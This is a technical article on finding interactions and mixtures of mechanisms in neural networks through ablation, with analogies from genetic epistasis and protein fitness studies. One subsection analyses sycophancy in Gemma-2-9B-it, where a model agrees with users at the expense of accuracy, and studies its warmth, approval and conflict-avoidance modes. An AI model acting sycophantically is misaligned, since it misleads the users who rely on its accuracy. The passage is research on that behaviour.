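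The ablation method is one possible explanation. Gong and colleagues replaced activations with zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from prompts with unrelated names. Gong and colleagues also tried means, random activations from other prompts and random noise, and the AUROC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. However, they took these replacements from ordinary task prompts, so none matches the unrelated names. *ObserverBench* (2026) reports that replacing whole groups of heads with their means also reproduces the known backup behaviour, which suggests that zero ablation alone didn't create it.

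Zero ablation doesn't seem to exaggerate the interactions either. In Gong and colleagues' runs, a backup head's average effect on the logit difference rises from 0.046 to 0.102 when the name movers are missing. That is an interaction of +0.056 per head, compared with an average of about +0.15 for the seven interactions from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The ranking also doesn't depend on ablation changing the scale factors in the normalisation layers, because freezing those factors raised the AUROC to 0.983.

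A difference in the output measure is at least as plausible an explanation. Gong and colleagues' ranking uses the scores of all tokens, and the difference between the two names accounts for less than 1% of each backup's effect on this measure. A head could therefore gain influence over other tokens while its effect on the logit difference stayed the same. Testing the three heads with both kinds of replacement and both output measures would distinguish between the explanations and take only 15 runs per prompt.

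### Interactions between weight rows

Without a known set, researchers often shortlist components that look unusual or have large effects when ablated alone. Tzanakakis and colleagues show that this can miss a lot. They studied rows of weights in the feed-forward layers of text and DNA models, each of which writes to one coordinate of the layer's output. In each of 22 models, they chose one row with an unusually large activation and compared it with five random rows from the same layer. Ablating the chosen row did more damage than ablating the median random row in 20 models, but the change in loss ranged from a 0.8% decrease to a 699% increase. Neither the size of a row's weights nor how concentrated they were in one direction reliably predicted the damage.

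They then examined combinations of ten such rows in DNABERT-2, using 256 stretches of human DNA. These included the pair from the first section, two rows in layer 9 with damages of 0.0218 and 0.0064 separately and 2.0400 together. A search that discarded rows with small individual effects would probably have missed both.

Small changes also make this interaction hard to see. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved both rows instead of removing them, the pair interaction was only 0.0528. If it grew in proportion to the product of the two changes, full ablation would give four times as much, or 0.21. The measured value was 2.0118, nearly ten times that. A search based on mixed derivatives at the intact model could therefore greatly underestimate the interaction.

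To check whether pair terms helped in general, they measured 118 masks that suppressed several rows at once. They used 78 to fit the models, 20 to choose how strongly to penalise large coefficients, and 20 for testing. The pair model has 55 coefficients, one for each of the 10 rows and 45 pairs. Under full ablation, R² (the fraction of variance explained) on the test masks was 0.581 for the additive model and 0.790 for the pair model, so the pair model left half as much variance unexplained. The table gives the median R² over 100 different splits of the same masks.

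| Prediction | Rows at half strength | Rows fully ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the single damages | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| The same sum, multiplied by one fitted factor | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Additive model with a fitted effect for each row | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Additive model plus all pair terms | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The negative values mean that adding up single damages was worse than predicting the average every time. The pair model had a smaller average error than the additive model in all 100 divisions. The coefficient for the two layer-9 rows was also the largest of the 45 pair coefficients, although no mask ablated only those two. This is good evidence for the interaction, but the remaining error under full ablation suggests that pair terms don't capture everything.

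SmolLM2-1.7B, which contains the cancelling pair from the first section, has a different pattern. Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated 36 of the 2,048 rows in one layer and found two whose loss caused severe damage. Ablating r227 raised the model's loss by 698.9%, and ablating r161 raised it by 287.2%. The row that cancels r161's damage, r749, had the second-largest activation in the layer, but ablating it raised the loss by only 2.2%. They then ablated these rows in pairs.

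| Rows ablated | Increase in loss | Sum of single increases | Pair interaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| r227 and r161 | 866.6% | 986.1% | −119.5 |
| r227 and r749 | 772.9% | 701.1% | +71.8 |
| r161 and r749 | 2.1% | 289.4% | −287.3 |

Ablating r749 offsets the damage from ablating r161 but worsens the damage from ablating r227. The weights of r161 and r749 point in more similar directions than those of any other pair among the layer's 200 largest rows, which rules out the simple explanation that the two rows write opposite signals that cancel. Tzanakakis and colleagues didn't ablate all three together, so the three-way interaction is unknown.

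Conditional co-ablation could give misleading rankings in this case. If S is r161, ablating r749 lowers the loss by 285.1 points instead of raising it by 2.2. The effect is much larger, so r749 would rank as a strong backup even though removing it repairs the model. If S is r749, the effect of ablating r161 almost disappears, so r161 would rank near the bottom. Researchers should therefore check whether each further ablation helps or harms the behaviour, and repeat the test with the roles reversed.

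It can also help to find the positions where a component affects the loss before looking for its partners. In GENERator, another DNA model, ablating one row raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Removing the row's contribution only at the first position raised the loss to 8.722, while removing it everywhere else left the loss at 6.386. A search for interactions with this row could therefore start at the first position.

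### Beyond pairs

Pair scores can miss an interaction that needs three components. For example, a three-way XOR of components A, B and C outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present. In the intact network, each pair interaction is −2, so the XOR looks like a set of strong ANDs. If C is absent, however, the interaction between A and B is +2. If C is present half the time, the average interaction between A and B is therefore zero.

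Shapley interaction indices average a pair's interaction over different sets of other components. They give each set size equal total weight, which is equivalent to including each other component independently with probability p and averaging over all p from 0 to 1. For the majority vote, the positive and negative interactions again cancel, so every pair scores zero.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model that predicts the XOR of three random binary inputs. The model's expected squared error is 0.5 if any inputs are missing and replaced with random values, and 0 if all three are available. Some indices, including Shapley–Taylor, assign the effect entirely to the triple and return zero for every pair. The standard Shapley interaction index divides the effect among the pairs and gives each a score of magnitude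 0.25, which looks like an ordinary pair interaction.

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that no single signed score for each pair can describe how features cooperate. For this XOR, though, the scores fail because they cover only pairs, and adding a score for the triple would recover the whole effect.

Their alternative describes each component with three numbers, all based on the gain from adding the component to every combination of the others. The unique part, U, is the smallest gain. The redundant part, R, is the gain when the component is alone minus the smallest gain. The synergistic part, S, is the largest gain minus the gain when the component is alone. The table applies these definitions directly to the output of simple mechanisms.

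| Mechanism | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate contributions of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OR of two | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR of two | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote of three | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decomposition separates an OR from an AND, but its three numbers don't distinguish every mechanism. The majority vote looks identical to an AND, even though any one of its components can be removed without effect when the other two are present. The results also vary with the measure, since an XOR looks redundant in the table but is purely synergistic when measured by prediction error with random replacements. Because the results depend on the most extreme contexts, one unusual mask can determine them.

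Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit and tested all 1,024 combinations with mean ablation. For each pair of heads, they recorded the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy in any context. Induction and S-Inhibition heads were mainly synergistic (synergy 0.383, redundancy 0.003), which agrees with the negative pair interactions in an earlier section. The duplicate token head and the induction head were purely redundant (synergy 0, redundancy 0.226), as we would expect if they do the same job. The name movers showed both (synergy 0.272, redundancy 0.165), which doesn't fit the paper's summary that heads with the same role are mainly redundant.

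Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since the full 26-head circuit has 67 million. Sparse Fourier methods need far fewer runs if only a few interactions are large. They write the output as a sum with one term for each subset of components:

output = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂ + …

Here each x is +1 if the component is present and −1 if it is absent. For the two-way OR, the constant is 0.75, the two single terms are 0.25 and the pair term is −0.25. The three-way XOR is very sparse. Its only nonzero term besides the constant is the product of all three x's, so every single and pair term is zero.

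SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses masks in a structured pattern to identify the large terms, much as an error-correcting code locates errors. ProxySPEX, a later method from the same group, fits decision trees to the outputs of random masks and reads the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX, but it assumes that a large interaction usually comes with large effects from some of its parts, which isn't true of a pure three-way XOR.

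A large group of backups isn't sparse in Fourier form. The eight-way OR has 255 terms besides the constant, all of the same size. The same function has only one term when written as damage from the intact network, the product of all eight ablations. Sparse Fourier search therefore suits interactions among a few components, while ablating a suspected group together is better for finding many backups.

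Random masks can also make different interactions impossible to tell apart. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, points out that two pair terms can have the same values in every mask used for fitting. If every mask that ablates both A and B also ablates both C and D, and vice versa, the data can't show which pair is responsible. New masks that ablate one pair without fully ablating the other solve this.

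### An order of search

It makes sense to start with the simplest account and search for interactions only when it fails on new masks, as Erramilli recommends. The following order combines that approach with the methods above:

1. **Set aside test data.** Choose some inputs and masks for testing before looking at any results. Use the same size of intervention that the finished account will have to predict.
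2. **Test an additive model.** First check whether multiplying all its predictions by one number fixes the error. In a small transformer, Erramilli found that this raised the R² of gradient estimates on new masks from 0.818 to 0.960. In a test of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, a rescaled additive model reached 0.983 and pair terms brought no detectable improvement, so there was no reason to search further.
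3. **Scan for interactions.** With up to a few hundred components, test every pair from the intact model. With more, use the marginal test or ablate components in groups. Don't exclude components because they have small effects alone.
4. **Search around what the scan finds.** Use each strong component or group as the known set in conditional co-ablation, and check the sign of every change.
5. **Test all combinations of a shortlist.** Ten components need 1,024 masks, which reveal every order of interaction among them. For a longer list, use a sparse Fourier method.
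6. **Test the interactions on the data from step 1.** Compare the additive model with one that includes the new terms, and with one that includes the same number of randomly chosen terms.

Some test masks must ablate the suspected components together. At a 5% ablation rate, a given pair is ablated together in one mask out of 400 on average. Twenty random test masks would therefore have a 95% chance of containing no such case, and including a real interaction would seem not to improve the predictions. It is better to add masks that ablate both components, only one, or neither, while varying the rest of the network, and to report the error on these masks separately.

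## Detecting different mechanisms on different inputs

The searches in the last section look for components whose effects depend on each other. In a mixture, a component's effect depends on the input instead. The first section's example, in which A handles half of the inputs and B the other half, therefore had a pair interaction of zero. Let g be 1 for inputs that A handles and 0 for the rest, and let a and b be 1 when A and B are ablated. The damage is

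D = ga + (1 − g)b,

which averages to 0.5a + 0.5b. The formula has terms in ga and gb but none in ab, because the interactions are between each component and the input.

Two components that each contribute 0.5 on every input have the same average effects as the components in the mixture. Only the effects on individual inputs distinguish the two cases, because A's effect in the mixture is always 1 or 0.

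With more routes, averaging can hide the whole mechanism. If ten routes each serve 10% of inputs, each has an average effect of 0.1. An analyst who keeps only components with an average effect above 0.15 discards all ten, although ablating them together destroys the behaviour on every input. This mistake is easy to notice because the remaining circuit does nothing. A missing route is harder to notice when the routes serve unequal shares of inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give 80% as the usual minimum for a circuit's faithfulness, so a circuit that omits a route serving 15% of inputs could still meet it.

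It therefore helps to report both a component's average effect and how often its effect is large. Small samples can also miss rare routes. If the network uses a route on 1% of inputs, a random sample must contain about 300 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one that uses it.

### Heterogeneity in genetics

Geneticists use the term locus heterogeneity for cases where different genes cause the same disease in different families. For example, inherited breast cancer can come from a harmful variant of BRCA1 in one family and of BRCA2 in another.

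Family studies test whether a disease and a stretch of chromosome are inherited together. The result is a LOD score, Z, the base-10 logarithm of how much likelier the family's data are if a causal gene lies nearby. Adding the scores across families assumes that they all share the same gene. If ten families score +1 and ten score −1, the total is zero. The usual remedy is to assume that only a fraction α of families carry the gene, which changes the total to

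Σ log₁₀(α·10^Z + 1 − α).

With α = 0.5, each positive family adds 0.74 and each negative one subtracts 0.26. The total is 4.8, well above the traditional threshold of 3.

Subtype analysis instead sorts cases by some other feature before looking for genes. Mary-Claire King's group located BRCA1 in 1990 by sorting families according to age at diagnosis. The evidence supported a gene in a region of chromosome 17 in families with early diagnoses and counted against it in families with late diagnoses.

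### The even-odd test

*A model and test for coordinated polygenic epistasis in complex traits* (Sheppard, Rappoport et al., 2021) proposes a test for coordinated epistasis that needs neither family data nor known subtypes. In coordinated epistasis, interactions between variants correlate with the variants' separate effects. This happens when whole pathways interact, as in the limiting-pathway model.

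The test gives each person two scores, one summing the estimated effects of the variants on even-numbered chromosomes and the other summing those on odd-numbered chromosomes. It then regresses the trait on the two scores and their product. The product's coefficient is negative if either pathway is enough and positive if both are necessary. (Pair interactions have the opposite signs because they measure damage.) Chromosome numbers are unrelated to pathways, but even an arbitrary split puts about half of the interacting pairs on opposite sides.

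In simulations of 10,000 people, the test detected coordinated epistasis 96% of the time, but with 1,000 people it did no better than chance. When the population contained two ancestral groups and the analysis didn't correct for them, the false-positive rate was 95%. Correcting for ancestry brought it back to 5%.

Sheppard and colleagues found coordinated epistasis in 18 of 26 UK Biobank traits, using a version of the test that covers all pairs of chromosomes jointly. They could repeat the analysis for ten of these traits with scores built from other datasets, and three were significant again. A more sensitive comparison of the individual chromosome pairs agreed for seven. They also point out that a disease with two subtypes, each purely additive, gives a positive result. The test can therefore reveal hidden subtypes but can't distinguish them from interacting pathways.

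To copy the test in a network:

1. Fit an additive model to random masks over a shortlist of components, which gives each component a score.
2. Split the components into two halves at random. For each new mask, add up the scores of the components present in each half to get S₁ and S₂.
3. Regress the output on S₁, S₂ and S₁S₂, and repeat with other splits.

For a two-part OR at p = 0.5, each component's score is 0.5. If A and B are in different halves, the output is 2S₁ + 2S₂ − 4S₁S₂, so the coefficient of S₁S₂ is −4. For an AND, it is +4.

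The test can miss interactions. If A and B fall in the same half, the coefficient is zero. An OR and an AND of equal size cancel out, and the test misses an XOR because its components have scores of zero. Interactions are also hard to detect when there are many small ones. With ten separate ORs, each split between the halves, the product contains 100 pair terms, of which only ten are real, and it explains a tenth of the interaction variance.

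This version also misses mixtures, because the average output under random masks is additive. In the genetic study, a person's own variants influence which subtype they develop, so a person corresponds to an input. An analyst can therefore leave the network intact and replace the two scores with scores for input cues that might trigger each route. The data must include inputs with both cues and inputs with neither. If every input has exactly one cue, the product of the two scores is always zero.

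Another option is to ablate each half in turn and look at each input separately. If the ten routes are divided five and five, ablating either half has an average effect of 0.5, well above the threshold used to discard them. On each input, one half has an effect of 1 and the other has none. This takes two ablated runs per input for each split. But if a route needs three components, a random split keeps them together only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, ablating either half breaks the route, so it is worth trying several splits.

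### One circuit, several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues show that a faithful circuit can combine unrelated mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found separate circuits for addition and for entity binding (remembering which object is in which box). Each circuit worked poorly on the other task, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. The same search on an equal mixture of the two tasks found a circuit with faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits' scores. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

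Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three names. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Those seven pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms, since one-way transfer may only mean that one variant needs all the components the other needs, plus more. Some of the smaller failures may also be noise, because the margin of error covers the choice of test prompts but not the differences between repeated circuit searches.

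The same components can also do different things on different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traced a circuit for each IOI prompt, recording which heads mattered and which directions in the activations carried signals to them. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. Pythia-160M's circuits clustered by the prompt's wording instead.

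The name mover L9H9 appears in both GPT-2 clusters but receives very different signals. When the answer comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the signals are more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Even so, an analyst who recorded only which heads mattered could miss the difference. Shared heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism when their outputs also match. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found both kinds of overlap between prompts that give examples and prompts that give instructions. On average, the two prompt types shared 73% of a task's relevant heads, and the outputs of those heads corresponded to the same kinds of words.

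*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how consistent circuits are across inputs, using six tasks and five models. For each input, it takes the 10% of heads and feed-forward blocks with the highest attribution scores. The components that appear for at least half of a task's inputs form the task circuit, which covers a median of 88.6% of each input's circuit. This high coverage isn't strong evidence against mixtures, because if two routes each serve half of the inputs, both meet the 50% threshold and the task circuit fully covers every input's circuit. When components must appear for at least 85% of inputs, average coverage falls to 60.8%.

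These circuits also weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred covered a median of only 3.9% of each input's circuit. This could be because each input has its own mechanism or because the attribution scores are unstable. Two attribution methods applied to the same task found component circuits with an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit).

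### Modes of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, ask whether it is several behaviours. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure and used persona prompts to induce three modes, in which the model agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The responses were similar enough that a language model correctly identified which of five personas had produced each one only 57.8% of the time, but linear probes on the activations separated the modes perfectly.

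The heads were much less distinct. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 had an effect in the warmth mode more than 1.5 times their average effect in the other two modes. No head was selective for either of the other modes. Even the selectivity of these 26 may partly reflect a general difference in sensitivity, since all six heads that Jain and colleagues list for layer 22 had their largest effect in the warmth mode.

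They also ablated pairs of heads in that mode. Effects are measured by KL divergence, which describes how much the next-token probabilities change.

| Heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | +0.014 |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | +0.006 |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | −0.015 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | −0.013 |

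Jain and colleagues call the first two pairs synergistic and the last two redundant. But if two heads back each other up, removing both should do more damage than the two separate removals combined. The pairs labeled redundant show the opposite. In each, removing at least one of the heads alone has a larger effect than removing both, which suggests that the two effects partly cancel.

The pairs may not interact at all. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's raw scores. Two heads with additive effects on those scores can therefore have a joint KL divergence from zero to twice the sum of their individual divergences, depending on whether their effects oppose or reinforce each other. All of these pairs are within that range.

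The persona prompts could also have created the modes. To check, Jain and colleagues wrote scenarios without personas, and new probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each mode had its own kind of scenario, such as a chance of promotion or a threat of anger, so the probes may have detected the situation rather than the mode. Probes trained on the persona prompts reached at most 81.7% on these scenarios, where guessing would give 33%. The study is therefore evidence for distinct representations with mostly shared heads, but it doesn't show that ordinary sycophancy is a mixture of mechanisms.

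### How clustering can invent mechanisms

Clustering algorithms such as k-means return as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the groups are real. Splitting a single bell curve at its mean gives two groups whose averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations. Splitting a new sample at the same point gives the same difference, so testing on held-out data doesn't show that the groups are real if the analyst uses the same scores to assign inputs to groups and to compare the groups.

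Real differences can also be gradual. When Rai and colleagues varied which object Qwen2.5-7B had to recall, the overlap between circuits fell steadily from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. Clustering would divide these circuits into groups even though the data contain no boundary between them.

Rai and colleagues tested clustering. They computed attribution scores for every connection on each input, kept the connections that accounted for 99% of the total, compressed the results to 20 dimensions and ran k-means. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, this gave seven clusters, each containing inputs from only one task. Within single tasks, the automatic method for choosing the number of clusters chose too many, so they used the known number of variants instead. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in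 neither direction, the clusters mostly separated the variants. The clusters' circuits showed a clear boundary in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for common and rare words only looked specialised. Repeated searches on words of similar frequency also gave different circuits. To check that their method could detect a real mixture, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components in six models, and the method found the difference. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although the method could still have missed accuracy differences of less than about one to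 three percentage points.

### A procedure for finding mixtures

1. **Measure effects on each input.** Set aside half of the inputs. On the other half, ablate each shortlisted component and record its effect, divided by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs so that easy and hard inputs are comparable. Record denoising effects as well, because both parts of an OR have noising effects of zero.
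2. **Plot them.** Draw a histogram for each component, and plot pairs of components against each other. In a two-way mixture, the points gather near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Read the inputs with the largest effects too, since a rare route may not form a visible peak.
3. **Test for more than one peak.** Hartigan's dip test measures how far the data are from the nearest distribution with a single peak. It is safer than asking whether two bell curves fit better than one, because two will also fit a single skewed peak better.
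4. **Cluster the first half.** Repeat with different random starts and different numbers of clusters. Gradient-based scores take less compute but can miss the components that matter. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026), which groups a model's sampled outputs by both meaning and attribution, lists its reliance on linear estimates as a limitation.
5. **Confirm on the second half.** If possible, assign these inputs with a rule based only on the text, such as the order of the names. Then ablate each cluster's components on every cluster's inputs. In a mixture, the damage is large on a cluster's own inputs and small on the others. Do the same for random groups of equal size, and repeat the circuit search within each cluster to see how much circuits vary by chance.
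6. **Attribute within the confirmed clusters.** In the two-way mixture, A's score changes from 0.5 overall to 1 in one cluster and 0 in the other. Repeat the pair tests in each cluster as well, because an OR on some inputs and an AND on others can cancel in the average. Report each cluster's share of the inputs next to its scores.

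## Ruling out interactions that are artefacts

A measurement can show an interaction even when every effect is additive. In a well-known example from human genetics, a group led by Gibran Hemani tested every pair of about 530,000 genetic markers for interactions affecting the activity of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people. Their 2014 paper reported 501 interactions, 30 of which passed a strict replication test in two other datasets, but they retracted it seven years later.

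### The retracted interactions

Within months, Wood and colleagues (2014) questioned these results in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*. They used whole-genome sequences from 450 people, which included variants that the original markers had missed. Many of the interactions replicated strongly, but in each case a single third variant could explain the whole effect. Hemani's group replied that most of their marker pairs were on different chromosomes, so the two markers couldn't lie on either side of an unmeasured cause.

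*Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci* (Hemani, Powell and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to the F-test, the standard test for interaction. Suppose a marker imperfectly tracks a nearby variant with a large additive effect. People with the same version of the marker then differ in whether they carry the variant, so the part of the trait the model leaves unexplained falls partly into two clusters, while the test assumes a bell curve. This raises the average and the spread of the test statistic. If researchers test such a marker against half a million others, some interactions with unrelated markers will look significant.

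This explanation may be incomplete. In simulations, false interactions of this kind seldom replicated, and their signs matched between datasets no more often than expected by chance, whereas the signs of the original interactions did match. The *Retraction Note* (Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues, 2021) raises "concern" about whether the interactions were biological but doesn't declare them all false. One of the fourteen authors, Greg Gibson, accepted the new interpretation but opposed the retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021), he argued that retracting the paper was unnecessary and could discourage scientists from correcting their own work.

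### How one cause can look like two

De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, explain the simpler case with one unmeasured cause, z, and two markers, x₁ and x₂. Only z affects the trait, but the researcher fits

trait = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂.

1. The markers track z imperfectly, so the terms for x₁ and x₂ leave part of its effect unexplained.
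2. If this leftover part correlates with the product x₁x₂, the regression attributes it to the product.
3. The interaction β₁₂ is then nonzero, although z is the only cause.

*Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* (Ignatieva and Ferreira, 2025) gives an example in which z occurs only in people who carry both markers. The best fit is β₁₂ = 1 with β₁ = β₂ = 0, which looks exactly like an AND. If z occurred in everyone with at least one marker, the data would look like an OR.

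The false interaction disappears if the two markers together capture z completely, or if one marker is independent of both z and the other marker. De los Campos and colleagues simulated additive traits using real human genomes. With 250,000 people and a cause that explained 1% of the trait's variance, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% found an interaction in up to 28% of cases. The rate rose with sample size and was highest when the two markers were weakly correlated (a squared correlation of 0.1 to 0.2). It stayed close to 5% for markers on different chromosomes, so the retracted results needed a separate explanation.

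The same reasoning applies to dictionary features and probes that detect a variable imperfectly. Suppose a network outputs 1 when a prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise, and 10% of prompts are harmful. Two features each classify 80% of harmful prompts and 80% of harmless ones correctly, with independent errors. The average output is 0.007 when neither feature is active, 0.10 when one is, and 0.64 when both are. An additive account predicts 0.19 when both are active, so the features seem to combine like an AND. If 90% of prompts were harmful, the same features would seem to combine like an OR.

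Adding a better label for harmfulness to the regression helps, but the label has to be very accurate. With a label that is right 95% of the time, the apparent interaction among prompts labelled harmless falls from 0.45 to 0.07. Among those labelled harmful it becomes −0.27, so the features look like backups. In simulations by Hemani and colleagues, realistic errors in the measured cause were likewise enough to leave the test inflated.

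Adjustment can also remove a real interaction. If an additive variable always equals the product of two others, its effect looks the same in the data as their interaction. Brown, Buil and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping*, adjusted for known additive variants and still found 57 of 131 replicated interactions significant. In a network, a researcher can tell the additive effect from the interaction by changing each variable separately.

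Random masks avoid this problem for whole components, but it returns when someone ablates imperfect directions. Suppose the output of a linear network depends on only one direction, u, and two probes have found directions at 60° to it on opposite sides. Projecting out either probe direction lowers the output by 25%. Projecting out both removes the whole plane, including u, and lowers the output by 100%. The pair interaction is +0.5, as if the directions were partial backups, even though there is no backup. If the probes were more accurate, at about 37° to u, the interaction would be −0.28. Subtracting a fixed vector for each direction, calculated from the intact run, makes the effects add up again.

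### The scale of the output

The choice of output measure can also create an interaction. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and its logit (the logarithm of the odds) for the right one is 4. Ablating A or B alone lowers the logit by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 4. The table also shows the same ablations for a model that starts at a logit of 0.

| Output measure | Intact | Either ablated | Both ablated | Pair interaction |
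|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, starting at 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| Loss (minus the log of the probability) | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.693 | +0.46 |
| Logit, starting at 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | −0.28 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 2.127 | 4.018 | +0.46 |

When effects are measured in probability, the two components look like backups if the model starts out confident and like parts that need each other if it starts out undecided. Loss is a convex function of the logit, so two harmful ablations with additive effects on the logit always have a positive interaction in loss. A small positive interaction in loss is therefore poor evidence that the components back each other up.

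Accuracy makes the problem worse because it can't go above 100% or below 0%. If the right answer leads by 3 on every prompt and each ablation lowers its lead by 2, accuracy stays at 100% after either ablation alone and falls to 0% after both, which looks like a perfect OR. If the lead starts at 1, either ablation alone reduces accuracy to 0%, which looks like a perfect AND.

It's usually best to start with the logit or the difference between two logits, because the final step from logits to probabilities is a known curve. But if a user will be harmed whenever a probability crosses some threshold, the interaction in probability matters even if it comes entirely from that curve. A rising curve alone can't produce a reversal, in which ablating A raises the output in one state and lowers it in another.

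### One curve over an additive score

Protein researchers face the same problem without knowing the curve. A mutation might change a protein's stability by a fixed amount, for instance, while the experiment measures something that levels off at both ends. "Global epistasis" models add up the effects of the mutations to get a score, s, and pass it through one curve. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, use

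y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

where L and U are the lowest and highest values the experiment can measure. They combine this curve with what they call reference-free analysis, which compares the average of all proteins containing a given amino acid with the average of all proteins, and then does the same for pairs and larger combinations. These are the terms of the functional ANOVA, with every sequence weighted equally.

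In 20 datasets, the curve raised the median variance explained by single effects on held-out proteins from 59% to 92%. When pair terms were also included, the median rose from 87% to 96%. The curve helped most where many proteins were at the limits of measurement. In one dataset on antibody binding, 99.9% of the 65,536 versions were at the lower limit, and the curve raised the variance explained by single effects from 1% to 97%. In another, almost every version was within the measurable range, and the curve made little difference.

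*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, a reply by Dupic, Phillips and Desai, argues that such a curve can hide real interactions. They simulated twelve mutations with additive effects and four pairwise interactions, then fitted an additive model. The errors followed a smooth curve that looked like a measurement limit. Park and colleagues had reported that their method didn't absorb interactions in a simulation built entirely from three-way effects. The results probably differ because Dupic and colleagues' interactions were all negative and acted alongside additive effects, so together they bent the output in one direction.

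The two groups also disagree about why readings pile up at the lower limit. Park and colleagues attribute this mostly to the range of the experiment. Dupic and colleagues think it often reflects strong interaction, as when an antibody binds only when several mutations are present together. In that case, an additive score would assign implausibly weak binding to most versions of the antibody, and the curve would then flatten those values. When the limit is well defined, Dupic and colleagues prefer censored regression, which treats readings at the limit as "at or below the limit" and leaves the values within range unchanged.

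Good fit alone can't show whether an interaction is an artefact. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025) fitted two models to the same data, one with a single curve and one with specific interactions, and both fitted well. But two mutations needed for the best antibody had strong effects in the interaction model and small ones in the curve model. The choice of model therefore changes the attribution scores as well as the interactions.

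A two-part OR shows how this happens in a network. If each component adds 1 to a score, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat reproduces the OR exactly. With only two components, nobody can distinguish the OR from the curved additive score by looking at the outputs. This changes with two separate ORs, A with B and C with D. Ablating both components of either pair removes that pair's contribution, but ablating one component from each pair does nothing. No single rising curve over an additive score can produce this pattern.

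A single curve is therefore the better explanation when an interaction's size depends only on the sizes of the separate effects. If some pairs interact much more than other pairs with similar separate effects, there is probably a real mechanism that a curve would hide. *MoCHI* (2024), a tool for protein data, can fit the curve and the pair terms together, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between them first.

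### Artefacts of ablation

**Unfamiliar states.** A network may keep working after one ablation but fail after two because its later layers receive activations unlike any in training. The pair interaction would then be positive even if neither component backed up the other. The size of the disturbance alone can't explain why removing the name movers revealed their backups, because removing matched sets of heads in the conditional co-ablation tests changed the output by a similar amount without revealing the backups.

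Gong and colleagues also checked for damage to unrelated text. They removed the name movers together with eight other heads and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence. The change was 0.09 when the eight heads were the known backups, 0.14 when they were chosen by conditional co-ablation, 0.24 when they were random, and 0.47 when they were the heads with the largest effects once the name movers were gone. Removing the name movers and their known backups therefore seems fairly specific to the task. This check doesn't measure how much of the interaction between the two groups comes from unfamiliar states, but a researcher could estimate that by calculating the same interaction for pairs of matched random groups.

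**Normalisation.** A normalisation layer divides an activation by its overall size, so removing one part amplifies the rest. Suppose an activation has three perpendicular parts, with lengths 2, 2 and 1, and the output is the length of the last part after normalisation. The total length is 3, so the output is 1/3. Removing one of the longer parts raises the output to 0.45, and removing both raises it to 1. The pair interaction is −0.44, although the longer parts affect the output only through the divisor. With the divisor frozen at 3, removing either or both of them has no effect, so the interaction is zero.

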